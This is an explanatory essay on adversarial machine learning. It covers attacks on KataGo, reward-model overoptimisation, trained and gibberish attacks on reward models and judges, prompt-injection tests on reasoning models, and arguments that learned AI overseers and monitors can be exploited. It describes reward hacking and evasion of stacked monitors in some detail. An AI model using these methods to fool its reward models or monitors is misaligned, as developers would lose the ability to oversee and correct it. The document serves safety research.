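People who build machine-learning systems have mostly treated these attacks as a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most did not know how to respond to attacks on their models and worried mainly about poisoning. When Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the general reaction was "Why do so?" Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that criminals need few resources to compute an adversarial example but a lot to build a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common trait.

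People who are unconcerned about attacks have not always assessed the risk carefully. The interviews in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) showed that most participants did not understand the subject well enough to secure their systems. The interviews also revealed evidence of semi-automated fraud against systems in use. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey that asked about incidents the media had not covered, concluded that attacks on machine learning occur but are less common than other security incidents.

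### Why recorded gradient attacks are scarce

The threat may be small. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and argues that many of the supposedly real attacks were carried out by academics without malice, and that others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. The argument fits road signs well, since someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it, which also works on human drivers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that attacks on commercial image services work less well than research papers suggest.

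Gradient attacks may also be scarce because attackers have easier methods, and because most of what attackers do goes unrecorded. For phishing and spam, the evidence favours the first explanation. Attackers evade deployed classifiers every day, and a phisher who can succeed by deleting a logo has no reason to compute gradients. The scarcity of gradient attacks therefore probably reflects how little effort attackers need, and is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would withstand a determined search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best one.

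Access to the model is not always an obstacle, either. A 2021 study found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes a documented case in which a data leak gave attackers the model, so they could query it on their own computers without limit. It also describes a documented case that amounted to brute-force evasion. The paper infers from these cases that real attackers first look for a way to get unlimited feedback.

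Under-reporting is harder to establish. A company that misses an attack has nothing to report, and investigators can seldom tell from a phishing page whether its author computed gradients or guessed. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues rephrased their own title as a question, asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." A security company could test this better by collecting pages that its detector passed with high confidence and that victims later reported, then checking whether the detector catches them after small random changes. If it caught many of them, that would suggest that someone had searched for precise perturbations, because small random changes would not undo a simpler trick such as leaving out a logo.

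## What happens when the adversary is itself trained

An attacker can train a second model to make a fixed target fail repeatedly, instead of searching for one altered input at a time. The second model learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such policies with simulated robots and called them adversarial policies. Their targets were less skilled than people, so they might have failed simply because they lacked ability. The board game Go allowed a harder test, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human player.

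### An opponent trained against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, has a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

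Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights, so it could not use the network's gradients.

The researchers adapted the self-play method that had trained KataGo. They trained the adversary on games against KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as data, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it took its opponent's replies from KataGo's network. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so they started with an early, weaker version of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, they moved to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

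The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while enemy stones remained in its territory. Under the scoring rules of computer Go, it therefore got no points for that territory. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

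A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, exploited a different weakness. It induces KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

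Amateurs beat this adversary, so the researchers had not just found a way to train a strong player with less compute. The position just before the ring is captured is an adversarial example for KataGo's network, because the adversary steered the game towards it and the network misjudges it in a way a person would not. The attack needs no perturbation budget, because the rules of Go already limit what the adversary can do, and the rest of the game shows whether the network evaluated the position correctly.

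### A weakness that people can use

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

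The trained adversary transferred poorly, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still modeled KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly mispredicted these opponents' moves. A person who understands the strategy can adapt it to a new opponent, so the human results are better evidence of how widely Go programs share the weakness.

### Three defences

Defences should be easy to build in Go, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves, and playing robustly does not conflict with playing well. An expert can also quickly teach a beginner to avoid the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences under these conditions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

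The first defence was already part of KataGo's training. Since December 2022, its developer had started a small share of its practice games from hand-made positions containing rings. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%, but after further training against the defended program, using 8% as much computation as the defence had, the adversary won 92% of games. Another retrained adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

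A separate adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and then needed to capture one in return, which a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of an arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained to win again. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. The researchers then trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It beat the final KataGo in 81% of games, with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo had used.

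The 81% win rate makes the defence look weaker than it was, because KataGo was using only 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the same adversary won 4% of games. The adversary from the ninth round is stronger evidence against the defence. It used 26% as much computation as the defended program and won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Nearly all these attacks used rings, which varied in size and in the stones inside them. A person can handle every variation in much the same way, but KataGo's defence against one variation carried over poorly to others.

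The third defence replaced the network's architecture. The developer of KataGo had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network learns a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary at 65,536 visits. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because playing only against itself may give a program little incentive to explore rings.

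It might still be possible to make Go programs robust. Retraining an adversary against a defended KataGo took more computation for each percentage point of win rate than the original attack had, so enough adversarial training might make attacks impractical. But finding attacks to train on also takes a lot of computation, 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search method called MADRID that needs less computation and works for some game-playing agents. Without training an opponent, it looks for situations in which an agent errs.

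### Optimising against a reward model

Developers of language models routinely train one model against another. They first show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

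The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The training favours any such response, including those the reward model overrates, even though nobody intends an attack. The true quality of the responses can fall while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in their place. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label the comparisons on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models either by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights, or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

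They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

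Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so true quality would rise half as fast as the score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

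Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score and reduced overoptimisation. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more. These results all measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one. If the large model's scores also differ from what people want, the experiment cannot detect that error.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much additional comparisons can help. In their model, the true qualities of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on the KL divergence and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true quality is at most:

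σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm appears because M comparisons can give information about at most 2M responses, and the best of N normally distributed values is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. If p is 1%, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to three million raises this ceiling by only 12%. The useful amount of optimisation, K, also grows only with the logarithm of M.

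Real responses are not independent, and a reward model can apply what it learned from one response to similar ones, so the formula could have been too pessimistic. Its shape still fitted experiments well. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger one, and the square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

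### Attackers trained to fool reward models and judges

Ordinary training finds a reward model's mistakes only by accident. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find them. They rewarded it for responses that the target reward model scored high and a second reward model scored low, and took this disagreement as a sign that the response was poor. An attack succeeded if the target scored the language model's response above an ordinary one but a judge rated the ordinary one higher.

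They attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. The table shows the success rates as judged by people and by two language models.

| Reward model attacked | Judged by people | Judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

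Each reward model had its own weakness. The first gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on the others. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model in the ordinary way, but for three times as long as was useful, people counted only 18% to 24% of its responses as successful attacks. Deliberate search therefore found far more errors than this overoptimisation did.

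The 24% in the table suggests that some of the responses that fooled the second reward model also fooled Llama 405B. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted an attack as failed if the judge's preference changed with the order of the responses. The judges also saw 128 prompts, while the people assessed 50 samples. Still, the same procedure with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge gave three times as many successes as with Llama 405B. A developer who measured the attack only with Llama 405B would have greatly underestimated it.

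Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data as examples of bad responses. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked on the new reward model. Language models could also train against it for up to three times as many steps before quality declined. The process took three times as much computation. The researchers reran the same kind of attack against each new version, and that attack misses any mistake that both reward models share. KataGo also resisted the adversaries it had trained against, but then lost to new ones.

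### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Long or flattering responses can mislead human readers as well as reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reward model would also favour text that no reader could mistake for an answer. They trained a language model to maximise the reward model's score, using a fixed substitution to turn each response into nonsense before it was scored. The attack needed only the scores, not the reward model's weights.

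The researchers mainly targeted a Llama-based reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark, then repeated the test on a Qwen-based one. For each model, they tried two kinds of substitution and compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Average score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
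| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised gibberish, first substitution | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Optimised gibberish, second substitution | +43.78 | +14.81 |

On the Llama-based model, 97.6% of the responses from the first attack and all 800 from the second scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The attacks' responses consisted of repeated fragments of code, punctuation and words from several languages.

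None of the random token sequences (words or pieces of words drawn by chance) beat GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based reward model, and only 1% did on the Qwen-based one. The reward models correctly reject ordinary gibberish, and the training found rare exceptions. This rules out the simpler explanation that reward models give arbitrary, often high scores to any gibberish because they saw almost none in training. Similarly, image classifiers can tolerate random noise but fail after a much smaller, chosen perturbation. A developer who checked a reward model with random nonsense would wrongly conclude that it was safe from this problem.

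The random sequences lacked the repetition of the optimised ones, so repetition alone might have raised the scores. A second comparison makes this less likely for the strongest attack. Before any training, text put through the second substitution averaged −18.15, and only about 1% of it beat GPT-5. The first attack also depended on length. Its responses scored about +7 when Zhang and colleagues cut them off at 1,792 tokens, and above +30 at the full 2,048.

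These results don't show that ordinary training would lead a language model to write gibberish, because Zhang and colleagues switched off the penalty that developers usually apply when a model moves far from its original behaviour. They also forced the text into a form that a language model would almost never produce. Their experiment shows how wrong a top-ranked reward model can be under an intensive search, but overoptimisation experiments are a better guide to normal use.

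Reward models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution have similar weaknesses. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) optimised short strings of tokens to raise these scores on eight competition problems, then added the strings to solutions of eight new problems. For one small model, the region of high scores around the optimised strings was 2.2 times as large as around random ones. The region was largest for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the strings did not raise that model's scores on the new problems, so the attack had exploited the particular solutions used to optimise the strings.

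### Whether capability or extra computation helps

KataGo lost to the ring-making adversary despite its skill, though searching longer before each move helped somewhat. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the undefended program when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million could be from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The search uses the same network to evaluate positions, so KataGo can keep misjudging a ring until it searches far enough ahead to find the capture.

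Language models can also spend more computation by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this helps them resist attacks. They used OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. In most tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

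Longer reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could reword a request for harmful information until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. Longer reasoning was also not enough against an attacker with full access to the model, who could directly optimise the numbers that represent words inside it. With no limit on those numbers, such attacks soon succeeded almost every time, although longer reasoning made restricted versions less successful.

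Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so resistance did not increase steadily with more reasoning. Doubling the number of attempts would slow down a person typing prompts but make little difference to an automated attacker.

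*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in 12 open models. Raising the limit on one model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions it ignored from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning as well as the final answer. For another model, the share of cases with no trace of the planted instruction in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. Each additional token is another chance for forbidden content to appear. If the chance is one in 10,000 per token, forbidden content appears in 1% of 100-token chains and 80% of 16,000-token chains. This matters most if the reasoning contains a secret that an attacker can read, or if the model can act while it reasons. A model that repeats a planted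 instruction and then rejects it has done no harm, and Wu and colleagues accept that the practical risk depends on the attacker's goal.

Extra reasoning helps less with images, as Yuan and colleagues found with commercial models. Zaremba and colleagues found that a version of o1 with vision classified perturbed images more accurately when it reasoned for longer, but it also improved on unaltered ones. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on perturbed images remained far below its accuracy on clean ones. When Claude relied on image descriptions from a vision model without adversarial training, more reasoning brought no improvement. Adversarially trained vision-language models were more robust than either of these systems. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* nevertheless argues that extra computation can help against attacks on images if the model can understand an unfamiliar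 input through its familiar parts.

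## The argument that any learned overseer can be exploited

KataGo and the reward models failed because researchers trained an opponent to look for their mistakes. Developers create a similar situation whenever they use one model to judge another. A learned overseer is any trained component whose judgement rewards, checks, filters or monitors another system. Some AI safety researchers argue that the system being overseen can exploit any learned overseer.

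In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) imagined one neural network that scores how good an outcome is and a second that tries to get the highest score. The second network has an incentive to find errors in the first, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that developers should make learned reward functions robust and regularly test them for loopholes.

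In March 2023 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, extended this reasoning from reward to other kinds of oversight in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its argument needs five premises:

1. A learned overseer decides which behaviour developers reward, which systems they release or which outputs they flag.
2. The overseer gives the wrong verdict on some inputs.
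3. The overseen system, or the process that trains it, gains by reaching those inputs.
4. It has the means to reach them, through knowledge of the overseer, repeated queries or transfer from a similar model.
5. Nobody corrects the errors in time.

Research on adversarial examples supports the second premise directly and the fourth in part. The others depend on how developers use the overseer.

### FAR.AI's ratings and forecast

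The essay gave subjective ratings to several ways of training or checking an AI system, based on how able the system would be to exploit its overseer and how much incentive it would have to do so.

| Use of the overseer | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work too complex for them | Medium | High | High |
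| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with repeated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Tests and inspection tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In amplification, a model answers a hard question by asking copies of itself to answer parts of it, and a new model then learns to imitate the combined answer. The model has little incentive to exploit its copies, because it does better by avoiding questions that would make them fail. But it has a high ability to exploit them, because it is well placed to know its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread to every answer that depends on it.

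In 2023, FAR.AI also estimated when researchers would solve adversarial robustness. It gave a 20% chance that this would happen before transformative AI (usually taken to mean AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did), a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would. These figures are one organisation's opinion, and they depend on an undemanding definition. FAR.AI counted the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could still always trick an AI into giving away 10% more in a trade.

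The essay gave the largest share to a late solution, on the expectation that AI would bring both more money and cheaper research to the problem. Its precedent was cryptography, where attackers broke one cipher after another for decades, including a 1975 standard that fell in 1999, while the standard adopted in 2001 has held. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because cryptographers choose a cipher's structure so that they can reason about it, whereas nobody chooses the rule that a network learns. The essay gave 35% to "never" because progress in machine learning tends to help attackers as well as defenders, and because people, despite their intelligence, can also fall victim to extreme manipulation.

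### Errors that exist and errors within reach

For an overseer of open-ended work, the second premise is hard to deny. Making the overseer larger is not enough to remove its errors. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found that size clearly improved the robustness of language models that had adversarial training, but made little difference to models trained only on ordinary data.

Most of the evidence, though, concerns an attacker who can set every pixel within a small budget. A language model can show its overseer only text that it generates, so it may be unable to exploit errors that such an attacker could. The language model can also have an advantage over this attacker, because its response doesn't have to stay close to a good one. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about malware, which doesn't have to resemble any harmless program as long as it gets past the detector.

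Suppose that a reward model overrates a certain kind of gibberish, and that a language model produces it once in 10²⁰ responses. Best-of-n sampling with 60,000 responses would almost never find it. Reinforcement learning would also be unlikely to find it at first, because it strengthens responses that the model has already produced. But a limit on the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model, would not necessarily keep the gibberish rare. Best-of-n sampling with 60,000 responses has a divergence of about 10 nats, and a model trained under that limit could produce the gibberish 23% of the time. The gibberish's initial rarity helps only by making it hard for training to find. That protection disappears if a series of responses leads to the gibberish, each scoring higher than the last and becoming more likely as training reinforces the one before.

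Experiments have found errors of both kinds. The overoptimisation results showed that ordinary training reaches some of them. The nonsense that outscored GPT-5's answers is weaker evidence for the argument, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce it.

### What the system gains

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises the overseer's score, so the third premise holds whether or not the trained system has aims of its own. Imitation learning instead trains a system to match demonstrations. Its closest equivalent to exploitation is overfitting, which FAR.AI considered relatively harmless. But imitation stops at roughly the skill of the people who gave the demonstrations, so a developer who wants a more skilled system has a reason to choose reinforcement learning despite the greater risk.

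A check that developers run only once, after training, provides no training signal. To exploit it, a system would have to work out that a check was likely, have long-term aims that passing would serve, and succeed without practice. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of systems that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen designed cars to get past emissions monitors, and some simulated organisms evolved to "play dead" when monitored. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the test. The organisms had no foresight, but selection acted on them over many generations, so they show what repeated checking can produce and tell us little about a single check.

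In practice, developers run most checks more than once. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that developers will be reluctant to abandon an expensive system over one failed test. They would probably adjust the training and test again. If a check misses a flawed system 5% of the time, and the developers try 20 versions without removing the flaw, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%, assuming that the results are independent. The developers have then selected for the check's mistakes, even though no version has tried to deceive anyone. Researchers do the same when they keep adjusting a model to improve its score on the same test set.

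Training directly against a test makes this worse. In 2017 Papernot and colleagues found that networks trained on slightly perturbed images could resist the usual attacks by masking their own gradients, yet still misclassify examples made for another model. The training had improved the networks' test results much more than the robustness the test was supposed to measure.

### Knowledge and number of attempts

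Secrecy can weaken the fourth premise. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a practical defence may be possible if developers never release a model and only allow queries to it, provided attackers can make few queries or none. The tests on commercial cars partly support this, as most stickers designed on public models failed. FAR.AI was less hopeful, because human attackers have often succeeded without seeing a model's weights or practising on it. Attacks that transfer between models give an overseen system a similar opportunity, especially if it shares a base model with the overseer.

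The number of queries available depends on how the overseer is used. Every response that a reward model scores during training is a query, so a run with a million responses gives the search a million attempts, far more than Lowd and Meek's attacker typically needed to disguise a spam message. A final audit may allow one attempt and return no score.

Because of this contrast, FAR.AI advises that if developers don't need an overseer to produce a training signal, they should prevent the overseen system from querying it and keep its results out of training. Tools that inspect a model's weights have a further advantage because a model can't directly control its weights, though it can influence them if its actions determine what data it later learns from.

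### Whether corrections arrive in time

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model. When training finds a response that the reward model overrates, the response starts to appear among those that people rate. They mark it down, and the developers retrain the reward model on the new ratings. Training may then find another error, which people correct in the same way. The reward model therefore has to be accurate only for the responses that the language model currently tends to give, even if an attacker could find many errors elsewhere.

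On this view, poor robustness means that developers need more human ratings than they would with a better reward model. But larger models have tended to need fewer, and companies have a commercial reason to reduce the number further. Greenblatt also thought that exploiting a reward model would mostly make a product less useful, not dangerous. The objection depends on people being able to recognise a bad response, and it concerns settings where no single mistake is a disaster.

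Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, accepted much of this for the ordinary case. If corrections never caught up, training would move from one error to the next and produce a system that was useless but probably not very dangerous. Gleave's main reply was that correcting the reward model could take an enormous amount of data. Suppose a faulty response can have any combination of 20 features. If the reward model learns from each correction which feature is at fault, about 20 corrections are enough. If it learns only to reject that exact combination, it may need more than a million. Developers would then do better to drop the reward model and have people rate the responses directly.

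The evidence on how far corrections generalise is mixed. Bukharin and colleagues needed only about 1,000 examples to stop their own attack on a reward model, while Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond the Board* that defences for Go programs stopped known adversaries but not new kinds. Human feedback during training more closely resembles the reward model case, since the reward model scores whatever the current system produces. But an overseer that developers stop updating is like the Go programs, because the search for a new adversary began after their defence was finished.

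Gleave also worried about what a system learns before it is corrected. If training rewards harmful behaviour for a time, later training might remove the cause of that behaviour or might teach the system to hide it better. Greenblatt expected such episodes to have little effect on how a system behaves in general. Neither had an experiment that settled whether a late correction undoes the damage.

One way to avoid the problem is to discard what the system learned from the faulty scores. Gleave suggested training the system against the current reward model, collecting human ratings of the result, updating the reward model, and then resetting the system to its state before that round. Developers would repeat this until people approved of the result. The reward model could still make mistakes, but the final system would keep none of the training that exploited them. The method would probably need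 much more data, and it would not help where people can't judge the work.

Greenblatt mentioned another alternative, direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. This appears to remove the first premise, but Gleave suspected that the method only makes the reward model implicit, since it starts from the same mathematical objective.

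Greenblatt's objection succeeds against the claim that every exploitable reward model ruins the system it trains. It is much weaker for an overseer that has to be right the first time, such as a filter that screens an AI agent's irreversible actions. The harm an error can do therefore matters as much as whether the error exists. FAR.AI gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model assigns +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for a crash and, by mistake, +3 for circling the block when certain stickers appear on road signs. An attacker can use the stickers to waste the passenger's time, but the error does not reward crashing.

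People also can't correct errors they don't notice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the counts from its monitor for cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), safeguards on current AI systems are improving, but the institute still found a way to bypass them in every system it tested.

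### Systems that do not aim at approval

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, drew a different conclusion in 2022. Turner considered AI designs in which one part proposes plans and another grades them. If the planner aims for high grades, it is by definition looking for plans that the grader overrates. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would never train a grader secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent. Turner argued that instead of trying to build a robust grader, developers should avoid building systems that aim for a grader's approval.

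Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she made him care most about her judging that he works hard, he would gain by deceiving her. If he instead cared about the work itself, he might still misjudge how to do it, but he would have no reason to look for ways to fool her or himself. He would also choose between plans without searching every possible plan for the one with the highest grade.

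With this proposal, Turner accepts that graders make errors and tries to make the third premise false. The proposal relies on the fact that a developer can score a system during training without giving it the aim of scoring well, just as a child praised for sharing may come to care about other children more than about praise. However, Turner did not offer a tested way to control which aim a system acquires. The proposal also leaves the training process in place. Reinforcement learning can strengthen overrated responses even in a system that does not aim for a high score, so a faulty reward model could still lead it away from what people want. Turner's argument is strongest for a capable system that plans, because such a system could find errors that training would never reach by chance.

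### Exact checks and learned ones

Taken literally, the claim that any learned overseer can be exploited is false. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so a developer could train a network to judge them and then check its answer for every position. If all the answers were right, no opponent could find an error, however much it knew about the network. FAR.AI also concedes that an unbeatable player for this game is easy to build. Turner's argument allows for such exceptions too, since a system with only a few actions has little chance of finding one that the grader misjudges.

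That method fails for longer inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ different responses of 200 tokens, so nobody can test a judge on all of them. A certificate can cover a huge number of inputs without testing each one, but only inputs near a particular input. An overseen system that can write any response isn't limited to those.

A proof checker comes much closer to an overseer that withstands unlimited search. It is an ordinary program that applies fixed logical rules to each step of a proof, and it rejects any proof with an invalid step, however long or persuasive the proof is. Apart from bugs in the checker, the main weakness is the statement it is given to check. For example, any claim about every whole number that is both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers. A system rewarded for proving theorems could exploit a badly written statement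 like this. If developers use a language model to turn ordinary requests into formal statements, that model becomes a learned overseer, with the same problems as any other.

An exact check can still be exploited if it measures the wrong thing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The game counted the points correctly, but the points were a poor measure of racing. Systems exploit differences between a check and its purpose, and training a check is only one way those differences arise.

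A narrow subject doesn't make a learned check exact either. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler describes an attempt to build a highly reliable check for a single kind of mistake. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, and the check was meant to stop it from adding any new injury to the story. The researchers used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophic behaviour. FAR.AI's essay cites the result as evidence that such models remain exploitable even after considerable adversarial training. The check only had to answer yes or no, but writers can describe an injury in endless ways, and recognising one requires understanding the story.

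The argument is most convincing for overseers like this one, which judge open-ended material and have errors that nobody can list or rule out. Most proposals for overseeing advanced AI need such overseers, because developers want them to judge honesty, helpfulness or harm, and nobody has an exact test for these.

### Several checks at once

If each of three overseers misses 10% of bad outputs, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of bad outputs get past all three. If instead 5% of bad outputs fool all three for a common reason, and their remaining mistakes are independent, each overseer still misses 10%, but about 5% get past all three, 50 times as many. Measuring each overseer separately would not reveal the difference.

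Overseers are likely to make the same mistakes if they share a base model, training data or human labellers. Even different models may fail together if they all see only the finished response and it leaves out the relevant fact. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend comparing several sensors, because an image that fools one camera may be inconsistent with what another records. FAR.AI recommends overseers that work in different ways, such as one that tests behaviour and one that inspects a model's internal workings. Even overseers of the same type don't always make the same mistakes, as Bukharin and colleagues showed by attacking three reward models.

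An adversary can undo much of this benefit. Independence describes how often overseers fail together on randomly drawn bad outputs, but an adversary can search for outputs that fool them all. Even with a joint miss rate of 0.1%, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of getting at least one bad output past all three. A search guided by the overseers' scores could be much faster. Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier and its detector together by treating them as one model, and FAR.AI acknowledges that a system could combine attacks on several overseers. Adding an overseer helps most when the system can't observe its verdicts.

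Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If three overseers each wrongly flag 2% of acceptable outputs, independently of one another, and any one flag stops an output, together they stop 5.9% of acceptable outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead operators to stop paying attention. Requiring two flags would stop fewer acceptable outputs, but an attacker would then have to fool only two of the three overseers.

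FAR.AI hoped that if at least one overseer escaped exploitation, it would warn developers. They would then have to investigate the cause. If they instead kept training the system until no overseer objected, they would be training it to satisfy the combined verdict, which would reward it for finding errors that all the overseers share.
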